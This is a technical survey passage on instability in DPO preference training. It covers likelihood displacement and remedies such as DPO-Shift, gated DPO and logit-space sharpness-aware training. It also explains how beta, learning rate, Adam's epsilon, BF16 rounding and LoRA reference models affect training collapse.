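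Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes during training to bring their ratio closer to the band. It changes the gradients but not the value of the loss, so one can add it to DPO or another loss. They report that calibration often produces the intended pattern across losses and model sizes, and that benchmark scores improved in several settings, though not consistently. Their analysis describes one pair under continuous gradient descent, whereas a real update averages over many pairs and usually goes through Adam. They offer the analysis as a guide to the direction of change and do not expect it to predict exact trajectories.

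Some losses let the push for the preferred answer and the push against the rejected one vary in strength independently. In DIL-BCE, one of several losses that Chen and colleagues analyse, these strengths are $d_w=\sigma(-\ell_w)$ and $d_l=\sigma(\ell_l)$, where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the two answers' log-ratios. If the log-ratios are −2 and −12, as in the worked example of DPO, $d_w$ is 0.88 and $d_l$ is almost zero. On Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE widened the gap between the answers, as DPO did, but largely avoided the joint decline in their probabilities.

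### Weakening the push against the rejected answer

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, change the ratio by multiplying the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_f=\beta\,\big[\ell_w-f\,\ell_l\big]$$

The push for the preferred answer is $\beta\sigma(-m_f)$, and the push against the rejected one is $f$ times that. The factor $f$ can stay fixed or change steadily during training.

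DPO's margin doesn't change when both log-ratios rise by the same amount $c$, which makes displacement possible. DPO-Shift's margin grows by $\beta(1-f)c$. With $f$ below 1, the loss is therefore lower for policies that keep both answers likely than for others with the same gap between the answers. However, the partition function no longer cancels, so minimising the loss is no longer equivalent to solving the RLHF problem. With $f$ above 1, the loss improves when both answers become less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried $f=1.05$ on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

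They also derive how weakening the push against the rejected answer changes a single step. Relative to DPO, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to $(1-f)(g_w\cdot g_l)$ and the margin in proportion to $(1-f)(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. For most pairs, then, the weaker push makes the preferred answer more likely than under DPO but the margin smaller. For the 28.6% of pairs where the first quantity was not positive, it makes the preferred answer less likely.

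The effect on probability can be very large. With $f=0.95$, perplexity on held-out preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so tokens were on average about four times as likely as after DPO. The effect on the quality of the model's own answers was much smaller. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o marked out of 10.

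| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.75$ | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tested 16 fixed or changing values of $f$ on each model. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, while every fixed value of 0.75 or less did worse than DPO on both. With so many settings and such small differences, the best scores may be partly due to chance. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response was to it. This favours a method designed to keep reference answers likely.

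A fixed factor weakens every push against a rejected answer, including the useful ones. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead weaken the push only when the rejected answer is already unlikely. They replace $f$ with a gate that depends on $s$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens:

$$\text{gate}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big),\qquad \alpha=50,\quad\tau=0.10$$

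The gate is 0.99 when the average token has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 when that probability is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The training software treats the gate as a constant when computing gradients, so training doesn't directly push the policy to change it. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities with $\tau=0.005$, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

The gate also keeps the gradient on the preferred answer strong. A drop in the rejected answer's probability counts for less, so the margin grows more slowly and the shared weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays higher. The table below shows both effects for log-ratios of −2 and −12, with beta at 0.1.

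| Loss | Push for preferred answer | Push against rejected answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.127 | 0.027 | 4.7 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 0.028 | 0.027 | 1.1 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.040 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| Gated DPO, average token probability 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1.0 |
| Gated DPO, average token probability 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.004 | 13 |

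Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. The numbers are changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model, and the last column covers responses unrelated to the prompt's two answers.

| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
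| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

With gating, the probability of the preferred answers rose slightly instead of falling sharply, but the margin was 8.5 instead of 14.5. Cal-DPO, an older method that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did almost as well for the preferred answers without a gate. DPO-Shift hardly helped here, although it improved perplexity in the other study. The runs lasted five or six passes over the data instead of the usual one, which gives displacement more time to build up.

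With the same default settings, gating raised the preferred answers' log-probability for all four models that Mouiche and Bahi trained, on both of their datasets. On Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary DPO lowered this log-probability by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how severe displacement is. LLaMA-7B had little displacement to correct, and after training with gating, its rejected answers were slightly more likely than before training.

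The evidence on answer quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts, and gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in each of the 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. This consistency is encouraging, but all the combinations use the same prompts, and a 52% win rate on only 30 prompts is hardly distinguishable from a tie. Mouiche and Bahi leave standard benchmarks and human judgements to later work.

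### Separate roles for the adapter and the base model

Stable Preference Optimization returns to the SFT term but gives the adapter and the base model different parts of the work. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, train LoRA adapters together with the base model's own weights. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\|g_l\|-\|g_w\|)\big]$$

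Here $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$ is the lowest SFT loss the base model could reach with the current adapter. To estimate it, the method copies the base model's weights and takes several SFT steps on the copy before each update.

For the base model's weights, the second term is an ordinary SFT term with weight $\lambda$ that raises the probability of the preferred answer. For the adapter, the term's effect is the difference between two SFT gradients, one computed with the current base model and one with the improved copy. These gradients nearly cancel once the base model fits the preferred answers well. Almost all of the lasting protection therefore comes from updating weights that a normal LoRA run keeps frozen.

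The third term penalises pairs in which the rejected answer has the larger gradient. If the preferred answer's gradient is at least as large as the rejected answer's, a small DPO step cannot lower the preferred answer's probability, but it can raise the rejected answer's. Jian and colleagues describe the term as a safeguard against that rise, but by their own analysis, preventing it requires the rejected answer's gradient to be at least as large as the preferred answer's.

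They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and report the percentage answered correctly.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| SFT, then Stable Preference Optimization | 49.3 | 54.4 |

Ordinary DPO erased all of SFT's gain on the smaller model, while the new method added 5 points to that gain. This is the clearest improvement in correct answers among the remedies that change the loss. But the main comparison is with plain DPO, so the 14-point difference doesn't show whether the new loss works better than a simple SFT term. The instruction-tuned Llama model's score of 5.1% suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format, so some of the later gains may come from learning that format.

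This is the only remedy here built around adapters, but its results provide little evidence about ordinary LoRA training. It also updates the base model, which gives up most of the memory that LoRA saves. If the base model is frozen, the disentanglement band still applies, but $g_w$ and $g_l$ are computed over the adapter's weights only. This restriction changes the gradients' lengths and the angle between them, so a factor or SFT weight that works in full fine-tuning may be wrong for an adapter.

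### Sharpness-aware training in logit space

The preceding remedies change how strongly DPO pushes on each answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* keeps the two pushes equal and changes where the software computes the gradient. Let $W$ be the weights of the output layer (the unembeddings) and $\theta$ all the other weights. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\left(W+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\|\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\|},\;\theta\right)$$

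At each step, the method moves the output layer's weights a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies the update to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Perturbing only the output layer adds 2 to 3% to the training time, whereas perturbing every weight would nearly double it.

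The theoretical argument follows the prediction error, meaning the difference between the model's probabilities and the training label. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\kappa$, one step multiplies the error $e$ as follows, up to a small remainder:

$$e_{\text{new}}\approx\big(1-s\,(\kappa+\tilde\rho\,\kappa^2)\big)\,e$$

Here $s$ is proportional to the learning rate and $\tilde\rho$ to $\rho$. When training pushes towards an answer, both are positive and the extra term makes the error shrink faster. When training pushes against an answer, $s$ is negative and the error grows, fastest where the curvature is high. A negative $\tilde\rho$ then slows the growth. For example, with $s=-0.1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the error grows by 5% per step without the correction and by 3.75% with $\tilde\rho=-0.5$. In a DPO run, the loss already includes the minus sign, so a single positive $\rho$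 covers both cases.

The analysis assumes fixed hidden states and considers only the push to lower an answer's probability, without the push to raise the preferred answer's. When both are included, displacement can't occur for single-token answers if hidden states are fixed, so the theory doesn't establish how much the method should help in real training. In measurements on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, however, preferred answers became more likely, rejected answers lost probability more slowly, and the model's most confident answer stopped gaining probability.

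Answer quality improved as well. The table compares DPO with and without the method, using win rates except for MT-Bench.

| Model and test | DPO | With logit-space training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, against preferred answers | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries, against preferred answers | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 23.1 |
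| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.49 | 5.79 |

The researchers tuned $\rho$ over three values and kept DPO's recommended settings. On Pythia, the best value improved all four win rates they measured, but the neighbouring values each lowered some of them, and the largest cut the summary score to 29.9. The output layer makes up 1.81% of Mistral-7B's trainable parameters in these runs, which is consistent with full fine-tuning. Most LoRA set-ups would freeze the output layer. One could still perturb it, but these results do not cover that case.

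In the refusal experiment on Gemma, DPO produced 46 test refusals out of 65, logit-space training 49, CHES filtering 51, and the last two combined 57. Filtering removes the most damaging pairs and logit-space training changes how the model learns from the rest, so it makes sense that using both works better than using either alone.

### When a lower probability does no harm

One objection to all of these remedies is that the preferred answer's probability sometimes should fall. That answer is only the better of two, and a third may be better than both. In the earlier example of three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the second is preferred when paired with the first. Under the best RLHF policy, its probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.29 with beta at 1, and to less than 0.0001 with beta at 0.1. A loss that prevents any fall would limit how much probability the policy can move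 to the best answer.

Razin and colleagues cite DPO's good record in general instruction-following, which supports the objection. Their filtering experiment also supports it, since refusals rose while the preferred refusals became less likely. So do the DPO-Shift results. At $f=0.95$, preferred answers were far more likely than after DPO, but MT-Bench scores were no higher on either model.

The objection is weakest in mathematics, where few answers are correct. Even there, raising the probability of the preferred answers doesn't guarantee that every wrong answer becomes less likely. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for the product of 11 and 12 and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect answers that it had written. They left out its most likely answer, which was wrong. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect answers in the pairs,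 but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

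## Collapse from learning rate, beta, optimiser settings and number precision

With the same preference pairs and loss, training can be stable at one learning rate and ruin the model at another. The settings that cause collapse also interact, so a learning rate that worked in one study can fail in another with a different beta, answer length, optimiser setting or number format.

### Why beta and the learning rate go together

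Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $h$ again the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so that the margin is $\beta h$. Under plain gradient descent, a small step on one pair changes $h$ by about

$$\Delta h\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. The gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ starts at one half for any beta, so beta and the learning rate affect the first step only through their product. A beta of 0.1 with a learning rate of 1e-8 gives the same first step as a beta of 0.001 with a rate of 1e-6.

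Beta has a large effect on later steps, because a smaller beta lets $h$ grow further before the gradient weight shrinks. The margin reaches 1 at $h=10$ when beta is 0.1, but not until $h=1000$ when beta is 0.001.

Most developers use Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so multiplying every gradient by the same number changes almost nothing. Early in DPO training, beta acts as such a multiplier. The learning rate alone therefore sets the size of the early steps, and beta matters only once the margins have grown.

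Suppose each early step under Adam raises $h$ by 0.1. With beta at 0.1, the margin reaches 1 after about 100 steps. With beta at 0.001, the margin is only 0.16 after 1,600 steps, and the gradient weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.46. Over a run of that length, DPO with such a small beta is close to unlikelihood training, the unweighted method that produced strings of "when" in the original experiments, and the learning rate is mainly what limits the updates.

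### Matched and retuned runs in mathematics

*Harnessing Negative Signals* used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics. The researchers first ran SFT on about 78,000 correct solutions from a stronger model, then ran DPO for one pass over about 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. With 32 pairs per batch, this took about 1,660 steps. They kept the product of beta and the learning rate at 1e-9 in the three runs mentioned earlier, one of which collapsed.

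| Beta | Learning rate | $h$ at a margin of 1 | Peak on MATH-500 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1e-6 | 1,000 | 80.9% | collapsed after the peak |
| 0.01 | 1e-7 | 100 | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | 1e-8 | 10 | 78.3% | stable |

In the run that collapsed, the average log-probability per token dropped sharply for both preferred and rejected solutions, the updates suddenly grew, and accuracy fell. This resembles an extreme form of likelihood displacement.

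Keeping the product of learning rate and beta fixed equalises the first steps under plain gradient descent, but the researchers used AdamW, which normally cancels beta's effect on step size. If it did so here, the run with a learning rate of 1e-6 would have taken first steps about 100 times larger than the run at 1e-8. The researchers report similar step sizes, which is possible if the gradients were tiny compared with epsilon, the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. Otherwise the runs differed in step size as well as in beta, and the learning rate may have contributed more to the collapse than beta did.

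Retuning the learning rate also suggests that the best rate is not set by its product with beta. The researchers tried four rates between 1e-7 and 1e-6 for each of the two smaller betas, and 2e-7 gave the highest peak for both. If the product determined the best rate, the two best rates should have differed by a factor of ten. The matched comparison had therefore run the smallest beta at five times its best rate and the middle one at half its best rate.

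| Beta | Peak at the matched rate | Peak at 2e-7 | Step of the retuned peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 80.3% | 81.2% | 1,600 |

The researchers conclude that a higher beta makes training more stable but may limit peak performance even after tuning. The stability claim fits the derivation. The claim about peak performance is based on a gap of 1.1 points between the best checkpoints of two runs, each scored with four solutions per problem. The best DPO configuration reached 81.3% when the researchers scored it again with 16 solutions per problem and different software, a point below its earlier peak. The published sweep also leaves out beta at 0.1, so the low peak in that row may come from its very low learning rate.

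The same study went on to remove beta altogether. Its loss, called REDI, has no reference model and no gradient weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss penalises the rejected answer. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a learning rate of 1e-6, accuracy peaked at about 80.8% and then collapsed, much as it had for DPO with beta at 0.001. At 2e-7, the same loss reached 81.7%, slightly above the best DPO run. Although nothing in this loss slows training as the gap widens, lowering the learning rate and picking the best checkpoint were enough to get a good model.

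Weakening the push against the rejected answer, by setting $\alpha$ to 0.8, also stopped the run at 1e-6 from collapsing, and it again reached 81.7%. It averaged 48.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for the best DPO run. Lower values of $\alpha$ tended to reduce the peak, much as small factors did in DPO-Shift.

### Length-normalised DPO

Answer length makes beta hard to compare between studies. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so tiny changes per token can add up to a large log-ratio in a long answer. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the log-ratios of two 20-token answers to differ by 0.5 per token, but those of two 5,000-token answers by only 0.002 per token.

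Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the answer's number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\ell_w-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\ell_l\right)\right]$$

With length normalisation, beta multiplies an average over tokens instead of a sum, so it has to be much larger to have the same effect. If both answers have 500 tokens, a length-normalised beta of 5 gives exactly the same margin as an ordinary beta of $5/500=0.01$.

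| Tokens in each answer | Ordinary beta equal to a length-normalised beta of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 |

A beta of 5 in one paper can therefore be a weaker constraint than a beta of 0.1 in another. The conversion also matters for the mathematics experiments, where solutions could run to 19,000 tokens. For a pair of 5,000-token solutions, the smallest beta in that study, 0.001, equals a length-normalised beta of 5, and the largest, 0.1, equals 500. A beta of 0.001 may be a moderate choice for answers of this length, even though it is far below the usual 0.1.

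When the two answers differ in length, no single ordinary beta is equivalent to a length-normalised beta. For example, with log-ratios of −2 for the preferred answer and −12 for the rejected one, and a length-normalised beta of 5, the margin is 0.1 if both answers have 500 tokens. It rises to 0.28 if only the rejected answer is cut to 200 tokens, and falls to 0.07 if only the preferred answer is.

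The pushes on the two answers are also no longer equal. The ratio of the push for the preferred answer to the push against the rejected one is $|y_l|/|y_w|$. This is 2.5 when the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 500, and 0.4 when the lengths are swapped. According to the analysis behind the disentanglement band, a low ratio makes the preferred answer more likely to lose probability. But longer answers often have larger gradients, which partly offsets this.

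The normalisation also breaks part of DPO's derivation, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels when it is divided by two different lengths. Length-normalised DPO therefore solves the original RLHF problem only when the answers are equally long.

Length-normalised DPO can work well in practice. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write texts that contain the statements supplied in the prompt and no others. They used the loss from Tülu 3 with a beta of 5, a learning rate of 1e-6 and batches of 128 pairs. On six tasks that required every supplied statement, the average score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 81.9% after SFT to 91.0% after DPO. Ordinary DPO and SimPO, a length-normalised loss without a reference model, gave similar results, though length-normalised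 DPO scored highest. The study compared quality, so its results provide little evidence about stability.

Dividing by length did not prevent collapse in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, where SimPO collapsed with beta at both 2 and 10, although the run at 10 lasted longer despite larger first updates. The practical advantage of normalisation is that one beta keeps roughly the same meaning per token on datasets with short and long answers.

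### Adam's epsilon and sudden divergence

Even when beta and the learning rate are well matched, a run can fail because of how Adam handles small gradients. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report frequent instabilities in which DPO training suddenly diverged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and on general instructions. In offline runs, all answers were written before training. In online runs, the current policy wrote new answers at every step. In semi-online runs, a copy of the policy wrote the answers and was refreshed every few steps.

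Adam updates each weight $\theta$ as follows, apart from a correction early in training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $a$ and $v$ are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is usually 1e-8. If the gradient is constant and much larger than $\epsilon$, then $a$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are nearly equal, and the update is about as large as the learning rate. The table gives the update as a fraction of the learning rate for constant gradients of several sizes.

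| Gradient | Update with $\epsilon$ at 1e-8 | Update with $\epsilon$ at 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1e-4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1e-5 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1e-6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1e-8 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

With the usual epsilon, Adam's updates hardly change even if the gradient shrinks a thousandfold. This counteracts the slowdown DPO would otherwise get when the gradient weight shrinks for most pairs, because Adam soon divides by a smaller number and restores the size of the updates.

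The remaining gradient may also be mostly noise from the choice of pairs in each batch. With Adam's common averaging settings of 0.9 and 0.999, pure noise of any size well above epsilon still moves a weight by about a quarter of the learning rate per step. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this may cause the divergence, since a small epsilon forces nearly constant updates even where the loss is flat.

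They raised epsilon, which they found reduced the collapses and improved stability overall. Training then converges more slowly, but they write that a higher learning rate or a higher limit for gradient clipping can compensate. Gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down whenever its total length exceeds a set limit. They used the larger epsilon for mathematics but kept the usual one for general instructions.

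| Setting | Mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Adam's epsilon | 1e-4 | 1e-8 |
| Clipping limit | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |

An Adam epsilon of 1e-4 is large for a model with 8 billion weights. If a gradient with a norm of 1.0 is spread evenly over those weights, each weight's gradient is about 1.1e-5. The update is then only a tenth of the learning rate, and it shrinks almost in proportion to the gradient. For most weights, Adam then behaves much like plain gradient descent with momentum.

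Raising epsilon also restores beta's influence on the size of the first steps. Cutting beta afterwards will then make updates smaller at the same learning rate, which would not happen with the usual epsilon. The same effect may explain why Kruzhilov's runs stalled under AdamW once beta was very small, since the gradients could have dropped to the level of epsilon.

The explanation is plausible, but Lanchantin and colleagues publish no comparison of runs that differ only in epsilon. The clipping limit and beta also change in the settings they list. The instruction runs are consistent with the explanation. With the small epsilon, refreshing the answer-writing model every 100 steps was too unstable, so the researchers refreshed it every 5 or 10 steps. In the mathematics runs, which used the larger epsilon and beta, refreshing every 100 steps worked well. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose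 from 47.4% to 58.9%, compared with 53.7% for offline DPO.

Likelihood displacement was probably not the main problem in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. The preferred answers' log-probabilities did not fall much there, and adding an SFT term did not help.

The researchers describe another collapse, in which answers became extremely short and scores on held-out problems fell too. It occurred in online training on mathematics when they kept the reference model fixed instead of periodically replacing it with the current policy, and faster training increased the risk. At the start of these runs, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so training on the pairs could make it favour short answers. Those answers then became the next training data. Offline DPO has no such feedback loop, and a larger epsilon would not remove the cause of this collapse.

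### Updates that vanish in 16-bit weights

Rounding can discard a reasonable Adam update. Many training set-ups store weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Between 0.0078 and 0.0156, neighbouring BF16 values are $2^{-14}$ apart, or about 6e-5.

A typical DPO update is about 5e-7, because Adam's updates are at most about as large as the learning rate in most steps. When an update of this size is added to a BF16 weight near 0.01, the result is much closer to the old weight than to either neighbouring BF16 value, so rounding to the nearest value restores the old weight exactly. A thousand such updates in the same direction should change the weight by 5%, but they never accumulate because each one is lost to rounding.

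The standard solution is to keep a second, 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master copy. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit values are less than 1e-9 apart, so the master copy records each update. After about 60 updates in the same direction, their sum exceeds half the BF16 spacing, and the 16-bit weight used for computation moves to the next value. The master copy takes four bytes per weight, or 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, so some developers leave it out and apply updates directly to the BF16 weights.

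Some small updates still take effect when applied directly to BF16 weights, because the spacing between BF16 values shrinks with the size of the weight. An update of 5e-7 is large enough to change weights smaller than about 0.00024. At low learning rates, training therefore changes mainly the smallest weights. A higher learning rate makes the updates larger, so more weights change.

A run without a master copy may hardly learn at a rate recommended for DPO, and raising the rate helps, so a developer can easily conclude that the recommended rate was too low. If the developer later adds a master copy and keeps the raised rate, all the updates take effect and the rate may be far too high.

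### How precision changes the best learning rate

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, measured how much rounding matters. A transformer consists of a stack of similar blocks, and they varied the number $k$ of blocks they trained while freezing the rest. If $\eta_1$ is the best learning rate for training only the last block, they found that the best rate for $k$ blocks is roughly

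$$\eta_k\approx\frac{\eta_1}{k}\ \text{ with a 32-bit master copy},\qquad \eta_k\approx\frac{\eta_1}{\sqrt{k}}\ \text{ with direct BF16 updates}$$

Their method, TipSweep, uses these rules to save computation by testing several learning rates on the last block and scaling the best one for the full model. In an SFT test on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, comparing five rates this way took about half the GPU time of one full training run.

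The derivation rests on three assumptions. One is that, at the best learning rate, a step lowers the loss by about the same amount however many blocks one trains. Another is that every block contributes about equally to that reduction. To first order, the reduction is then proportional to

$$\eta\,k\,\phi(\eta)$$

where $\phi(\eta)$ is the share of the intended reduction that survives rounding. With a master copy, $\phi$ is 1, so keeping the reduction constant requires $\eta$ to fall as $1/k$. With direct BF16 updates, the remaining assumption is that $\phi$ grows in proportion to $\eta$, because a higher rate lets more updates through. The reduction is then proportional to $k\eta^2$, and $\eta$ has to fall only as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

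Chen, Villar and Hayou tested the rules on two DPO set-ups, each for one pass over the data with eight pairs per batch.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B, after SFT |
| Blocks | 16 | 32 |
| Preference pairs | 61,141 | 24,000 |
| Loss | ordinary DPO | length-normalised DPO |
| Beta | 0.1 | 5 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |

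The best rates followed both rules approximately for both models. On the smaller model, they also differed greatly between the two number formats.

| Blocks trained | Best rate with a 32-bit master copy | Best rate with direct BF16 updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7e-6 | 2.2e-5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.7e-7 | 1.1e-5 | 16 |
| 16 | 1.7e-7 | 5.4e-6 | 32 |

When all 16 blocks are trainable, the best learning rate in BF16 is 32 times the best rate with a master copy. A published learning rate is therefore of little use without the number format. Using the BF16 rate with a master copy would overshoot the best rate, and the researchers found that the loss rises more steeply above the best rate when more blocks are trainable. However, they were looking for the lowest loss and did not establish the rate at which a run collapses.

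Two further tests support rounding as the cause. The first kept the gradients and Adam's running averages in 32 bits and rounded only the weights to BF16. The best rate still followed $1/\sqrt{k}$, including for DPO on the smaller model. The second used stochastic rounding, which moves a weight up or down at random so that the average change is correct. An update of 5e-7 to a weight near 0.01 would then shift it to the neighbouring value about once in 120 steps. With this method, the best rate followed $1/k$ and dropped to the level of the 32-bit runs, even though the weights were still in BF16. The second test covered only SFT, but it isolates the rounding method well.

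The theory is weakest for DPO with a master copy. Over the first 3,000 steps on the smaller model, the first-order approximation had a larger error in this case than in the others, and the error grew with the number of blocks. It stayed below 100% and declined during training. The assumption of equal contributions held reasonably well in the same measurements.

The exact best rates are also uncertain. With a master copy, the loss curves were flat near their lowest points, especially when the researchers trained few blocks of the 7-billion-parameter model, so small differences between runs could change which rate was best. The researchers chose the rates by the DPO loss. The loss on held-out pairs gave similar results, but neither loss shows whether preferred answers kept their probability or whether the model's own answers improved. In one SFT experiment on code, rates several powers of two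 apart gave nearly the same test scores when fewer than half of the blocks were trainable, although one rate gave a clearly lower training loss.

The rules describe changes in the number of trainable blocks within one model. They do not predict how the best learning rate changes with model size, and the DPO experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. The $1/k$ rule also does not hold for LoRA, since the best rate for adapters with 32-bit weights fell only as about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in an SFT test.

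## The reference model when only an adapter is trained

DPO needs log-probabilities from both the policy and the reference model. In full fine-tuning, the two models are separate copies because training overwrites the policy's weights. LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so a single copy can serve as both. This saves a lot of memory, but it can give the wrong reference model if SFT also used an adapter.

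### One copy of the base model for both roles

An adapted matrix is $W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ with the adapter on and $W$ with it off. For each batch, the software runs the model with the adapter on to get the policy's log-probabilities, then with the adapter off to get the reference model's. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, has a function that temporarily disables adapters for uses such as DPO.

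Switching the adapter off to get the reference model saves the memory of one full copy of the model. For 7 billion parameters, that is 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 3.5 gigabytes at QLoRA's 4 bits. By comparison, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a Llama-style model of that size has about 40 million parameters, or 80 megabytes. The saving can decide whether a run fits on one GPU, and *DPO Full Training vs. LoRA* (Marie, 2024) suggests LoRA for single-GPU set-ups for this reason. The GitHub user alvarobartt pointed out that a tutorial for Mistral 7B loaded a second model it didn't need, and another user solved a memory problem by removing it. Switching the adapter off does not save computation, since the reference model still needs its own forward pass.

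An ordinary adapter starts with $BA$ at zero, so the policy and the reference model begin identical. With some other initialisations, they do not. PiSSA, which Hugging Face also supports, fills the adapter with the principal components of $W$ and subtracts them from the frozen weights. Switching off a PiSSA adapter therefore leaves a model without those components, which differs from the model that training started from.

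### When SFT also used an adapter

Suppose a developer trains an adapter during SFT and then continues training the same adapter with DPO. The policy correctly starts as the SFT model. But switching off the adapter to get the reference model also removes the SFT updates, so the reference is the base model.

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the amounts by which SFT changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios, measured correctly from the SFT model. With the wrong reference model, the margin is

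$$m=\beta h+\beta\,(s_w-s_l)$$

The second term is a constant for each pair, and it should not be there. If beta is 0.1 and SFT raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 20 and the rejected one's by 5, the margin starts at $0.1\times(20-5)=1.5$. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.18 instead of 0.5. Other pairs can start elsewhere:

| Change in log-probability during SFT | Starting margin | Starting loss | Starting gradient weight |
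|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred +20, rejected +5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| Preferred +20, rejected +20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Preferred +5, rejected +20 | −1.5 | 1.701 | 0.82 |
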